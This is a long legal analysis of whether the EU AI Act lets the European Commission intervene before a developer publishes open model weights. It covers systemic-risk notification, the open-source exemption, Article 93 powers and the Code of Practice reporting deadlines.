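# Whether the EU AI Act lets a regulator intervene before open weights are published

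## How the Act regulates general-purpose models and why published weights are different

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages. Most of them cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models that many of those products run on. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of these models through its AI Office.

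A general-purpose model consists largely of its parameters, or weights, which are numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts until the model performs well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. Others release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Whether the Commission can intervene before the weights are published depends first on a few definitions.

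### Which models and which developers the rules cover

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give an indicative one. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic in which the Act counts computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on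 a large amount of data. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess falls outside the definition however much computation its training took, and an unusually versatile small model can fall within it. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and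 harmful manipulation as examples. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines for classing a model as general-purpose. The Commission can also decide to put a model in this class even if it falls below the threshold.

The developer of such a model must test it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

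All these duties fall on the provider, which is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

Offering a model as a free download can therefore count as placing it on the market. Paragraph 53 of the European Commission's guidelines includes among its examples a developer's first upload of a model to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it directly. The provider is then the developer, not the company that runs the repository. When a model is first released this way, publishing the weights also places it on the market, so a rule that applies only from placement takes effect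 when the first copies are already going out.

The supply has to be part of a commercial activity. This is easy to show for a company that gives a model away and sells services around it, but harder for a university group. The Commission wants to judge such cases one by one, though it says in a footnote that models that academic groups and research non-profits trained purely for research are not representative of what the Act should cover.

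The other qualification comes from the word "first", because a model may already be on the market when its weights are published. If a developer sells access to a model over the internet in March and publishes the weights in June, the model has been on the market since March. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, from the start of the large pre-training run, as long as the original developer is the one who keeps working on it. On that view, publishing the weights in June is not a new placement, and the Commission will have had three months to examine the marketed model before anyone could download it. Internal use can have the same effect if the developer depends on the model to deliver a product or service to others. The hardest case for a regulator is therefore a model that nobody outside the developer has used before its weights are published.

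### What an open-source licence changes

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act exempt a provider from some of the paperwork if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The table shows which duties remain.

| Duty | Other general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
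|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

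The legislators reasoned that open models help research and innovation, and that a provider who publishes the weights and describes the model has already been fairly transparent about it. However, published weights reveal little about the training data, so the two duties concerning data still apply.

The European Commission reads the open-source exemption as requiring a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and distribute the model without payment. A licence that limits use to research fails this test, as does one that requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. A provider that releases weights for download on such terms must still complete the full paperwork, even though many people will call the model open source. The Commission accepts licence terms that forbid uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights,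 if the terms are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

The last sentence of Article 53(2) limits the exemption. In the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, it reads: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." An open licence therefore makes no difference to the duties of a provider whose model is in that class. Whether an open-weight model is in the class matters much more, because the provider of an exempt model does not have to write a technical file, so the AI Office cannot count on there being one to request.

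### What a provider can still do after release

The Act applies the same duties to hosted and downloadable models with systemic risk, but the two differ in what anyone can do after something goes wrong. Suppose that a month after release, researchers find that a model gives real help with a type of cyberattack that the developer's tests missed.

If the developer hosts the model, every request passes through its servers. The developer can retrain the model and give all users the new version at once. It can also filter out dangerous requests, close the accounts of the people who made them, restrict access to customers it has checked, or switch the model off. These measures can't undo an attack that has already happened, but they stop people from using the model to help with another.

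A developer who has published a model's weights can delete the file from the repository, upload a corrected version and ask people to use that instead, but this doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies run on other people's machines without any connection to the developer, who usually doesn't know who has them, and any holder can put the file back online elsewhere. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, the downloaded copies are also trained to refuse them, but holders can remove the refusals with further training.

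A provider that releases a model under an open-source licence generally has no legal ground for demanding the copies back. To count as open source under the guidelines, a licence must guarantee that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model, and it must let recipients redistribute the model. A more restrictive licence might give the provider a legal ground, but the provider would still have to find the people who hold copies and sue them, probably in several countries.

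The provider's duties also do not pass to everyone who alters the weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 3.3 × 10^24, which is a very large training run. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking. The threshold is high for good reason, since a low one would burden thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. But once the weights are public, it leaves the Commission with one provider who has lost control of the model and many users who are not providers.

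The EU's legislators have acknowledged this difference in control, though in another part of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material, where the provider intends that use or fails to guard against it. Recital 12 of that regulation lists possible safeguards. Cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse both shape the weights themselves, but filtering requests and detecting abuse work reliably only if someone controls the user's access to the model. The recital accordingly mentions following up cases of misuse as a possible measure for providers "retaining effective control" through a platform or web interface. When users get round the safeguards, it calls for corrections that are reasonable given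 how the provider released the system, with open-source releases as the example. This guidance covers one ban on AI systems and does not set a standard for general-purpose models, but it acknowledges fairly clearly that the two kinds of provider cannot be expected to make the same corrections.

The Act's remedies have the same problem. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. If those definitions carry over to models, withdrawal means preventing further supply, and a provider can do its part by taking the file down. Recall means getting the product back from its users or putting it out of use, and no provider can do that for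 weights on thousands of private machines.

The difference between published and hosted models has limits. Far fewer people can run the largest models than can download them, because the hardware is expensive, and a file removed within an hour will spread less than one that stays up for a year. The weights of hosted models can also leak, and the Commission counts cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights among the serious incidents that providers of models with systemic risk must report. But providers try to prevent theft, whereas they choose when to publish, so a regulator who wants to influence the outcome of publication must act before then.

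### Who enforces the rules, and since when

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office does the daily work, but it is not an independent agency, and the Commission makes the formal decisions. Under Article 3(47), any reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission.

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could decide whether a model posed systemic risk, but it could not punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, require providers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from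 the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

Providers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The July 2026 amendments did not change this date in *Article 111*. If a model's weights were already public before August 2025, even full compliance in 2027 will come long after their release.

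It remains unsettled whether the Act lets the Commission intervene before a developer publishes open weights. One view is that it does not, because the Act requires no licence for a release and its sanctions come afterwards. Another is that duties which start during training, above all the duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the compute threshold, give it an early chance to intervene. The most far-reaching view is that the Commission can use interim measures to order a developer to withhold a model.

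## The view that the Act acts only after release

Developers of general-purpose models have duties under the Act, but no provision requires them to get permission from the Commission or anyone else before releasing a model or its weights. The view that the Act acts only after release follows from this. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the view bluntly, saying that the Act "only regulates AI models that are placed on the EU market". The guide relies on the Act's exclusion of models still in research or prototyping, but most of the case for the view does not depend on that exclusion.

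### Notification without a waiting period

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or the day it becomes known that it will. The provider must include the information that shows the condition is or will be met, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the more strictly regulated class.

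The only decision Article 52 attaches to a notification is how to classify the model. The article sets no deadline for the Commission, does not require the provider to hold the model back in the meantime, and attaches no legal effect to the Commission's silence. Under Article 52 alone, a provider that sends its notification on Monday and has heard nothing by Friday can publish the weights that day.

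According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, the Act requires the provider to evaluate the model before first placing it on the market, but lets the provider choose between internal testing and independent outside testers. Those who see the Act as a law about released models can answer that the provider judges its own model, and nobody outside has to approve the result.

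### Two places where EU law does have a gate

The EU has controlled large mergers in advance since its first Merger Regulation of 1989. Under the current regulation (European Union, 2004), companies above certain turnover thresholds may not carry out a deal until they have notified the Commission and it has cleared the deal. This ban is known as the standstill obligation.

| | Large mergers | Models with systemic risk |
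|---|---|---|
| When to notify | Before carrying out the deal | Within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of its becoming known that the model will |
| Going ahead while the Commission looks | Forbidden | Article 52 does not forbid it |
| Commission's deadline | 25 working days, then 90 more if it has serious doubts; extensions possible | None |
| Effect of silence | Clearance, once the deadline has passed | None |
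| Highest fine | 10% of turnover, including for going ahead too early | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but not for going ahead before the Commission replies |

Companies can in theory merge by default too, if the Commission misses its deadline. The European Union's *Suspensory Effects of Merger Notifications and Gun Jumping* (2018), a paper for the OECD, notes that in practice the Commission always decides. Until then the companies have to wait, and the Commission can punish them if they don't. In 2009 it fined the energy company Electrabel 20 million euros for taking control of another firm before clearance, although it had already concluded that the acquisition raised no competition concerns. In 2018 it fined the telecoms group Altice 124.5 million euros, partly because Altice had started giving instructions to a company it was still waiting to buy. Under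 the AI Act, by contrast, a provider breaks no rule merely by publishing before the Commission has read its notification.

In the same paper, the EU gives separate reasons for the two obligations. Notification brings deals to the Commission's attention. The standstill prevents harm before the Commission has examined a deal, and it spares the Commission from having to separate merged businesses, which is often very difficult or impossible. The AI Act requires notification but not a standstill, although the case for a standstill is stronger for weights than for companies. The Commission can order a merged group to sell what it bought, and if that does not restore the earlier situation, it can take other measures to do so "as far as possible". No order can bring back a file that strangers have copied. This is a fair reason to think the legislators should have included a standstill, but much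 weaker evidence that they did.

The other pre-sale check is in the AI Act itself, which requires a provider to show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For some systems, an outside testing organisation, called a notified body, must confirm this. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, the provider's own check is enough for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Systems in regulated products such as medical devices go through the usual procedure for that product.

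In July 2026 the legislators made the Commission responsible for some of these outside assessments. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces recital 35 of the amending law, which gives the Commission this task for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, the tests take place before release and must verify that the system "may be placed on the market". Notified bodies will do the testing on the Commission's behalf.

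This check before sale covers few systems. Where a company builds on its own model, Article 75 leaves most regulated products to other authorities, and the Act lets providers assess most other high-risk uses themselves, so the check applies mainly to biometric systems. The requirements for those systems apply only from 2 December 2027. The check also doesn't cover the underlying model. A company that built a face-recognition product on its own general-purpose model might have to wait for a certificate before selling the product, but it could publish the model's weights without one.

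The legislators therefore knew how to require approval before release, and wrote such a requirement into the same Act for something else. That supports the view that they deliberately left it out for models. The 2026 law is weaker evidence of this than the original Act, because its recitals describe it as targeted changes to fix implementation problems, and it barely concerned the rules for models. In 2023, by contrast, legislators were still deciding those rules.

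### What the legislators chose in 2023

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for foundation models, the large models that the Act now treats as general-purpose. The European Parliament added some in its amendments of 14 June 2023. These set out general principles for AI, such as human oversight and technical robustness, and specified that providers of foundation models would comply with them by meeting the requirements of Articles 28 to 28b. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) describes the new Article 28b as imposing legal requirements on the models' providers. Parliament thus wanted binding duties, which differ from a requirement to apply for a licence.

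The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, had not settled their position. In September, a note from the Council of the European Union (2023) still listed foundation models among the larger political questions, along with prohibitions, governance and exceptions for the police. Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, then proposed a three-tier system. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with three AI companies, describes the first tier as transparency requirements for all foundation models and the second as additional requirements for "very capable" ones.

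In November, Germany, France and Italy turned against this approach. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), they were under pressure from their own AI companies and wanted self-regulation through a code of conduct. IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* reports that members of Parliament walked out of a meeting when governments asked to exempt foundation models altogether. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

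The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* summarises the result as obligations for all general-purpose models and further obligations for models with systemic risk. The deal combined parts of Parliament's text with the Council's structure and borrowed from two recent laws on large technology companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

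The public argument was therefore between binding duties and a voluntary code, and a licence would have gone further than either. Negotiators may still have considered one, since the final negotiations took place behind closed doors, and the absence of licensing from the public positions is weaker evidence than a vote against it would be. But three of the largest member states were resisting even binding duties, so there was little prospect of agreement on prior approval.

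The AI Act borrows from the Digital Services Act, which supervises online platforms already in operation. This also fits the view that the AI Act works after release. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls enforcement of the Digital Services Act the closest precedent for the AI Office's work. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the duties taking effect, and then against several other companies, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. A regulator can work at that pace with a platform because the company can still change the service when the case ends.

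### What the Commission can ask of a provider

Without a requirement for approval before release, the Commission has to rely on the measures it can request under Article 93. Christoph describes requesting these measures as the last of three escalating powers, after demanding information and evaluating the model. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine.

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* sets out three kinds of measure. Under point (a), the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties on documentation, copyright, the training summary and the EU representative. A provider can write a missing document after release as well as before it, so point (a) is as useful for published weights as for hosted models. But it does little about a dangerous model, because it does not mention Article 55, which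 contains the testing, risk-reduction and security duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a provider for skipping those tests, but point (a), as worded, does not let it make the provider run them.

Under point (b), the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Before the weights are published, such a measure could include keeping the model as a hosted service, but a measure requested after publication cannot affect copies already downloaded.

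Point (c) of Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It does not repeat the condition that an evaluation must come first, but any measure under the Article must be necessary and appropriate. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and those definitions are the best available guide to what the terms mean for models.

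Withdrawal concerns systems still "in the supply chain", which could include copies of the weights that other people have uploaded to other sites. But Article 93 allows requests only to providers, and someone who re-uploads a file is normally not the model's provider. The Act calls a business that passes on another company's product a "distributor", but again defines the term only for AI systems. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 93 to make the owner of another site take the file down.

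No provider can recall every copy, but a serious effort would arguably be enough, because the Act defines recall as any measure "aiming" at the return or disabling of a system. The provider could write to the companies it knows are using the model, ask repositories to remove their copies and announce the recall publicly. Many established firms would probably cooperate, and the model would disappear from some commercial products. But someone who wanted the model for a crime would keep it, and the recall would not even cover a hobbyist with a copy at home. Recall concerns only systems "made available to deployers", and the term "deployers" excludes people who use AI privately and non-professionally.

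### Whether "restrict" covers a model not yet released

The power in point (c) to restrict a model's availability is the best reply to the view that the Act acts only after release. Placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time, so a power to restrict "the making available" should cover it. Point (c) does not expressly limit this power to models already in circulation. EU courts also tend to favour readings that let a provision achieve its purpose, and a restriction on open weights achieves much more before publication than after it.

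The case that the Commission can intervene before the weights are published is strong when the model is already on the market as a hosted service. A developer that has sold access since March and plans to publish the weights in June is already a provider, and publishing them would make the model available in a new way. A request from the Commission to offer only hosted access would be a restriction in the ordinary sense of the word. It would come after the model's release but before the publication of its weights, which nobody can undo. The claim that the Commission can do nothing until the weights are public is therefore probably wrong for such models.

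The reading is weaker for a model that nobody outside the developer has used. The developer can argue that it becomes a provider, and so can receive a request under Article 93, only when it places the model on the market. It can also argue that "restrict" does not mean "forbid". For AI systems, the 2026 version of Article 75 refers to decisions "prohibiting or restricting" their availability, while Article 93 uses "restrict" without "prohibit". This difference is weak evidence because the legislators wrote the two passages years apart, and Article 93 also allows withdrawal, which can be just as severe as a ban.

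A better argument for the developer comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164*, which presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce providers' obligations. If that is their purpose, the Commission would probably have to identify an obligation that the developer had already breached before publication. The broad reading is defensible for an unreleased model, but a developer would have serious grounds to challenge it in court.

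Even if the broad reading is right, Article 93 requires the Commission to act if it wants to stop a release. A developer may publish unless the Commission intervenes in time, whereas merging companies have to wait for its clearance. Whether the Commission can intervene through interim measures is a separate dispute. Article 93 also allows a negotiated delay. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. For example, a provider might promise to offer hosted access for six months before publishing the weights, but the Commission cannot use this procedure to impose a delay the provider has not offered.

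## The view that duties during training give the regulator an early opening

The Commission can negotiate a delay or ask for a restriction only while the weights are unpublished, so the AI Office has to know about a model before its release. The Commission holds that the Act provides for this. Its FAQ lists notifying the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk" among providers' duties, and under its guidelines, the duty to assess risks begins when training starts.

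The guidelines encourage informal contact between providers and the Commission during training, with the stated aim of making compliance easier and to "ensure timely market placement". They do not say that this contact gives the Commission a real chance to intervene before publication. One can infer from the text that it could also help the Commission slow a release, but the strength of that inference depends on what providers have to hand over and when.

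### Notification before training begins

Of the two dates in Article 52, the useful one for a regulator is the day it becomes known that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk. That day can come long before release. According to recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

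The European Commission turns this into a procedure in paragraphs 30 to 32 of its guidelines. Before the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds a model's general abilities from a great deal of data, the provider estimates the total computation it will use. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has at most two weeks to tell the Commission and must do so "without delay". If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected use, during training and afterwards, and notify the Commission if it becomes clear that the total will pass the threshold.

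Providers must count the pre-training run, fine-tuning and the computation spent on generating private synthetic data, even data they discard. They can leave out safety testing and failed experiments. They can use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for a forecast, but it matters near the threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may end up at 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin the guidelines allow.

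If a developer plans from the start to train a model far beyond the threshold, the notice should reach the AI Office at about the time training starts. It can come much later if the developer extends training. Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and does not notify anyone, then adds a long round of further training that will take the total past 10^25. The two weeks start only when the developer knows the total will pass the threshold, which could be shortly before release. Since Article 52 does not make the provider wait, it could publish the weights first and notify the Commission a few days later. Doing this deliberately would be hard to square with the words "without delay", but a provider could argue that it had met the two-week limit.

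The timing is nevertheless one of the better-supported parts of the Commission's reading. The guidelines are not binding, but on this point they add little to Article 52, which explicitly refers to a requirement that a model has not yet met.

### What the notice leaves out

Under the guidelines, the notice should include the estimated amount of computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. The provider sends the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page tells providers to use for official documents.

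Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines require the notice to describe what the model can do, which the provider could only forecast before training. They also don't require the provider to give a planned release date or say whether it intends to publish the weights, though it may well know both at that point.

A provider can send the AI Office a complete notice without saying whether the model will be open or closed. This omission is odd, because Recital 112 says that early information helps the AI Office anticipate releases and is especially important for models planned for open-source release, since measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out afterwards. The recital is probably the best evidence in the Act that legislators wanted the regulator to have time before open weights come out. Without any change to the law, the Commission could close much of this gap by asking for this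 information on its form, though a provider might answer that Article 52 does not oblige it to reply.

A provider notifies the Commission once for each model. If a company notifies at the start of training, sells hosted access for a year and then decides to publish the weights, it does not have to send a second notice, because the Commission still treats the published model as the same model.

### How a provider can contest the classification

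In its notice, a provider can argue that its model should not be in the systemic-risk class. It can try to show that the model will not match the most advanced models, and that the presumption based on computation is therefore wrong. Or it can accept that the model is that capable and argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason.

A provider that contests the classification has to supply the evidence. According to the guidelines, this should include the capabilities it has measured or expects, such as benchmark scores or forecasts of those scores from smaller training runs. The Commission strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as the number of parameters, the architecture, the training techniques and the tools the model is likely to use. The AI Office therefore learns far more about the model than it would if the provider accepted the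 classification.

The Commission will not remove a model from the class on the basis of safeguards the provider has built in or plans to build in, since these manage the underlying risk without eliminating it. This makes particular sense for open weights, because otherwise a developer could get a model out of the class by training it to refuse dangerous requests, even though a competent user might remove that safeguard once the weights are published.

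Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. This takes time, but the guidelines state explicitly that presenting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), a summary of the Commission's text, gives the same reading. A developer therefore gains nothing, at least formally, by filing a weak objection and publishing while the Commission considers it.

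If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties for systemic-risk models end on the day it informs the provider. An open-weight model under a qualifying licence then regains its exemption from most of the paperwork. The decision may rest on forecasts, because the provider may have made its case before training. The Commission therefore accepts on the condition that the provider notifies it again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can also still designate the model later.

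Acceptance may become more common as the technology advances. The Commission reads "the most advanced models" as a moving standard, and it will consider how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model just above that threshold will look less like a leading one if its competitors use many times as much computation. This is a reasonable way to keep the class small, but each acceptance removes a model whose provider would otherwise have had to report on its risks before release.

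### One model from the start of pre-training

Notification gives the Commission a date and a number, but the guidelines make the larger claim that the provider's substantive duties also begin during training. Paragraphs 22 to 24 base this on the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, which also determines whether publishing the weights counts as a new release. The Commission takes this view because developers distil models into smaller ones, compress them and merge their weights, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

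In the Commission's view, a provider must therefore assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from the start of the large pre-training run. The provider can combine routine checks with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". The guidelines do not list these decisions, but publishing the weights must surely be one, since it is the only one the provider cannot reverse.

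Much in the Act supports this view. Article 55(1)(b), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its placing on the market and use. A duty to deal with risks from development would be strange if it began only after development ended. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page also refers to providers "taking appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle". However, the Commission itself chose pre-training as the starting point. Article 55 does not mention it, and recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot create duties by themselves. A developer can also raise a more serious objection, that the Act does not treat it as a provider until it releases something.

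Even on the Commission's terms, it is unclear when the duties start. Under its guidelines, risk assessment runs through the model's entire lifecycle, which suggests that the duties start on the first day of pre-training. But elsewhere the guidelines apply the systemic-risk duties to the provider "from the moment when the model meets the condition". Under the presumption based on computation, that is when the total passes 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP passes that threshold a fifth of the way through training, so the difference between the two readings hardly matters. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP passes it about nine-tenths of the way through, so the second reading would leave the regulator only the last part of training and whatever time the developer takes before release.

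### The provider tests its own model

Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The article sets no date for this, but recital 114 expects the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The recital is not binding, but this reading of the article is hard to dispute. The tests are meant to find and reduce systemic risks, and for a model first released as a free download, that has to happen before release.

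The Act does not set a test score, for example on help with biological weapons, that automatically makes it unlawful to publish a model's weights. The duty to "assess and mitigate" still sets some limit. If a provider's own tests showed that a model gave substantial help with such weapons, and the provider published the weights without doing anything about it, it would have a hard time arguing that it had mitigated the risk and could expect a fine. But the Commission would have to prove the breach, and by then people would have the weights.

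The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) goes further than the Act on this point for companies that sign its chapter on safety and security. They promise to run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as a given amount of training computation, and at least one full risk assessment before they place the model on the market. In that assessment, the company identifies and analyses the systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Under Measure 4.2, it commits to go ahead with development or release only if it has found the risks acceptable, and to keep the model off the market where necessary.

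A signatory to the Code must decide whether the risks are acceptable before it goes ahead, but it writes the criteria, applies them and makes the decision itself. The AI Office can later check whether the company followed its own rules and whether those rules were good enough, and the Code requires the company to justify both.

The Code requires safeguards to suit the way the company plans to release the model and to withstand attempts to remove them by further training. For downloadable weights, this rules out relying on refusals or on monitoring users' requests. One safeguard the Code suggests is to withhold the weights at first while giving access in other ways, but a signatory can choose other safeguards if it can show that they are adequate. The Code also requires companies to protect the weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them, unless a more capable model is already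 available for download.

### When documents from signatories reach the AI Office

The Code sets deadlines for two documents. A company's safety and security framework explains how the company tests its models and decides whether a risk is acceptable. The model report applies the framework to a particular model. In the table, "release" means first placing the model on the market.

| Document | What the AI Office learns | Latest date |
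|---|---|---|
| Notification under Article 52 | Estimated computation and the method of estimation | Two weeks after it becomes known that the model will cross the threshold |
| Framework | The company's tests, risk criteria and planned safeguards | Five business days after the company approves it. Approval is due within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
| Model report | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for going ahead | The day of release |
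| Interim model report, if the company delays the full one | The reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risk landscape | "Without delay", with the full report up to 15 business days late |
| Updated model report | What has changed, with a new assessment | Five business days after the company approves the update |

The framework is due by the earlier of two deadlines. If a company notifies the Commission at the start of a long training run, the AI Office should have the framework about five weeks later. If the company notifies late, the deadline tied to release comes first, and the framework is due at least a week or so before the model is released.

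The framework covers the company rather than one model, so a company that already has one on file may have nothing new to send when it begins training its next model, unless it needs to change its methods. The AI Office can still learn something about the future from the framework. For risks the company divides into tiers by capability, it must estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed. A forecast that the company will reach a dangerous level of cyber capability within nine months is more informative to a regulator than a FLOP figure, although it may be a wide range and the company may revise it.

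The model report is much more detailed. It describes the model and gives the results of every test relevant to understanding its systemic risks. For each test, it explains how the company ran it and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. It also compares the risks with and without safeguards, which is close to what one would want to know about weights that anyone can alter. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and if the company used no outside evaluators, the report must explain why. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

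The Code commits the company to creating its report before placing the model on the market, but the company can wait until the day of release to send it to the AI Office. If the first release is an upload of the weights, the AI Office may open the report while people are already downloading the model.

The permitted delay makes this worse. A company may send the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. In the interim report, the company must explain why it finds the risks acceptable, but it need not include the test results behind that conclusion, the description of the safeguards or the outside evaluators' reports. This delay is tolerable for a hosted model, but the Code also allows it for open weights. The AI Office's best protection is the good-faith condition, which it could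 use by making clear that it will not readily accept a delay for a company that plans to publish weights.

The Code is less definite about a model that is already on the market as a hosted service when the company decides to publish its weights. A company must update its model report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, it must finish the update before making the changed model available. Publishing the weights changes the risks a great deal, and the Code lists "release and distribution strategies" among the sources of systemic risk. But the weights may be the same ones the company already runs on its servers, so it could argue that it has changed only how people access the model. In that case, it would have a reasonable time to complete the update. Treating publication as a change to the model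 fits the Code's purpose better, and the Code requires signatories to interpret their commitments in light of that purpose. Even then, the AI Office gets access to the update within five business days of the company approving it, which may be after publication.

### What a developer that has not signed must supply

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act, including notification, and Article 55(2) requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

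In the guidelines, the European Commission says it expects a provider that has not signed the Code to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. The page on submitting documents lists these reports among what providers should file, and describes them as covering how such a provider intends to comply.

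The guidelines do not set a date for the report relative to notification or release, and they do not require a model report as such. A non-signatory could therefore notify the Commission when training starts and publish the weights months later without missing a deadline, though it would breach Article 55 if it had not done the underlying work.

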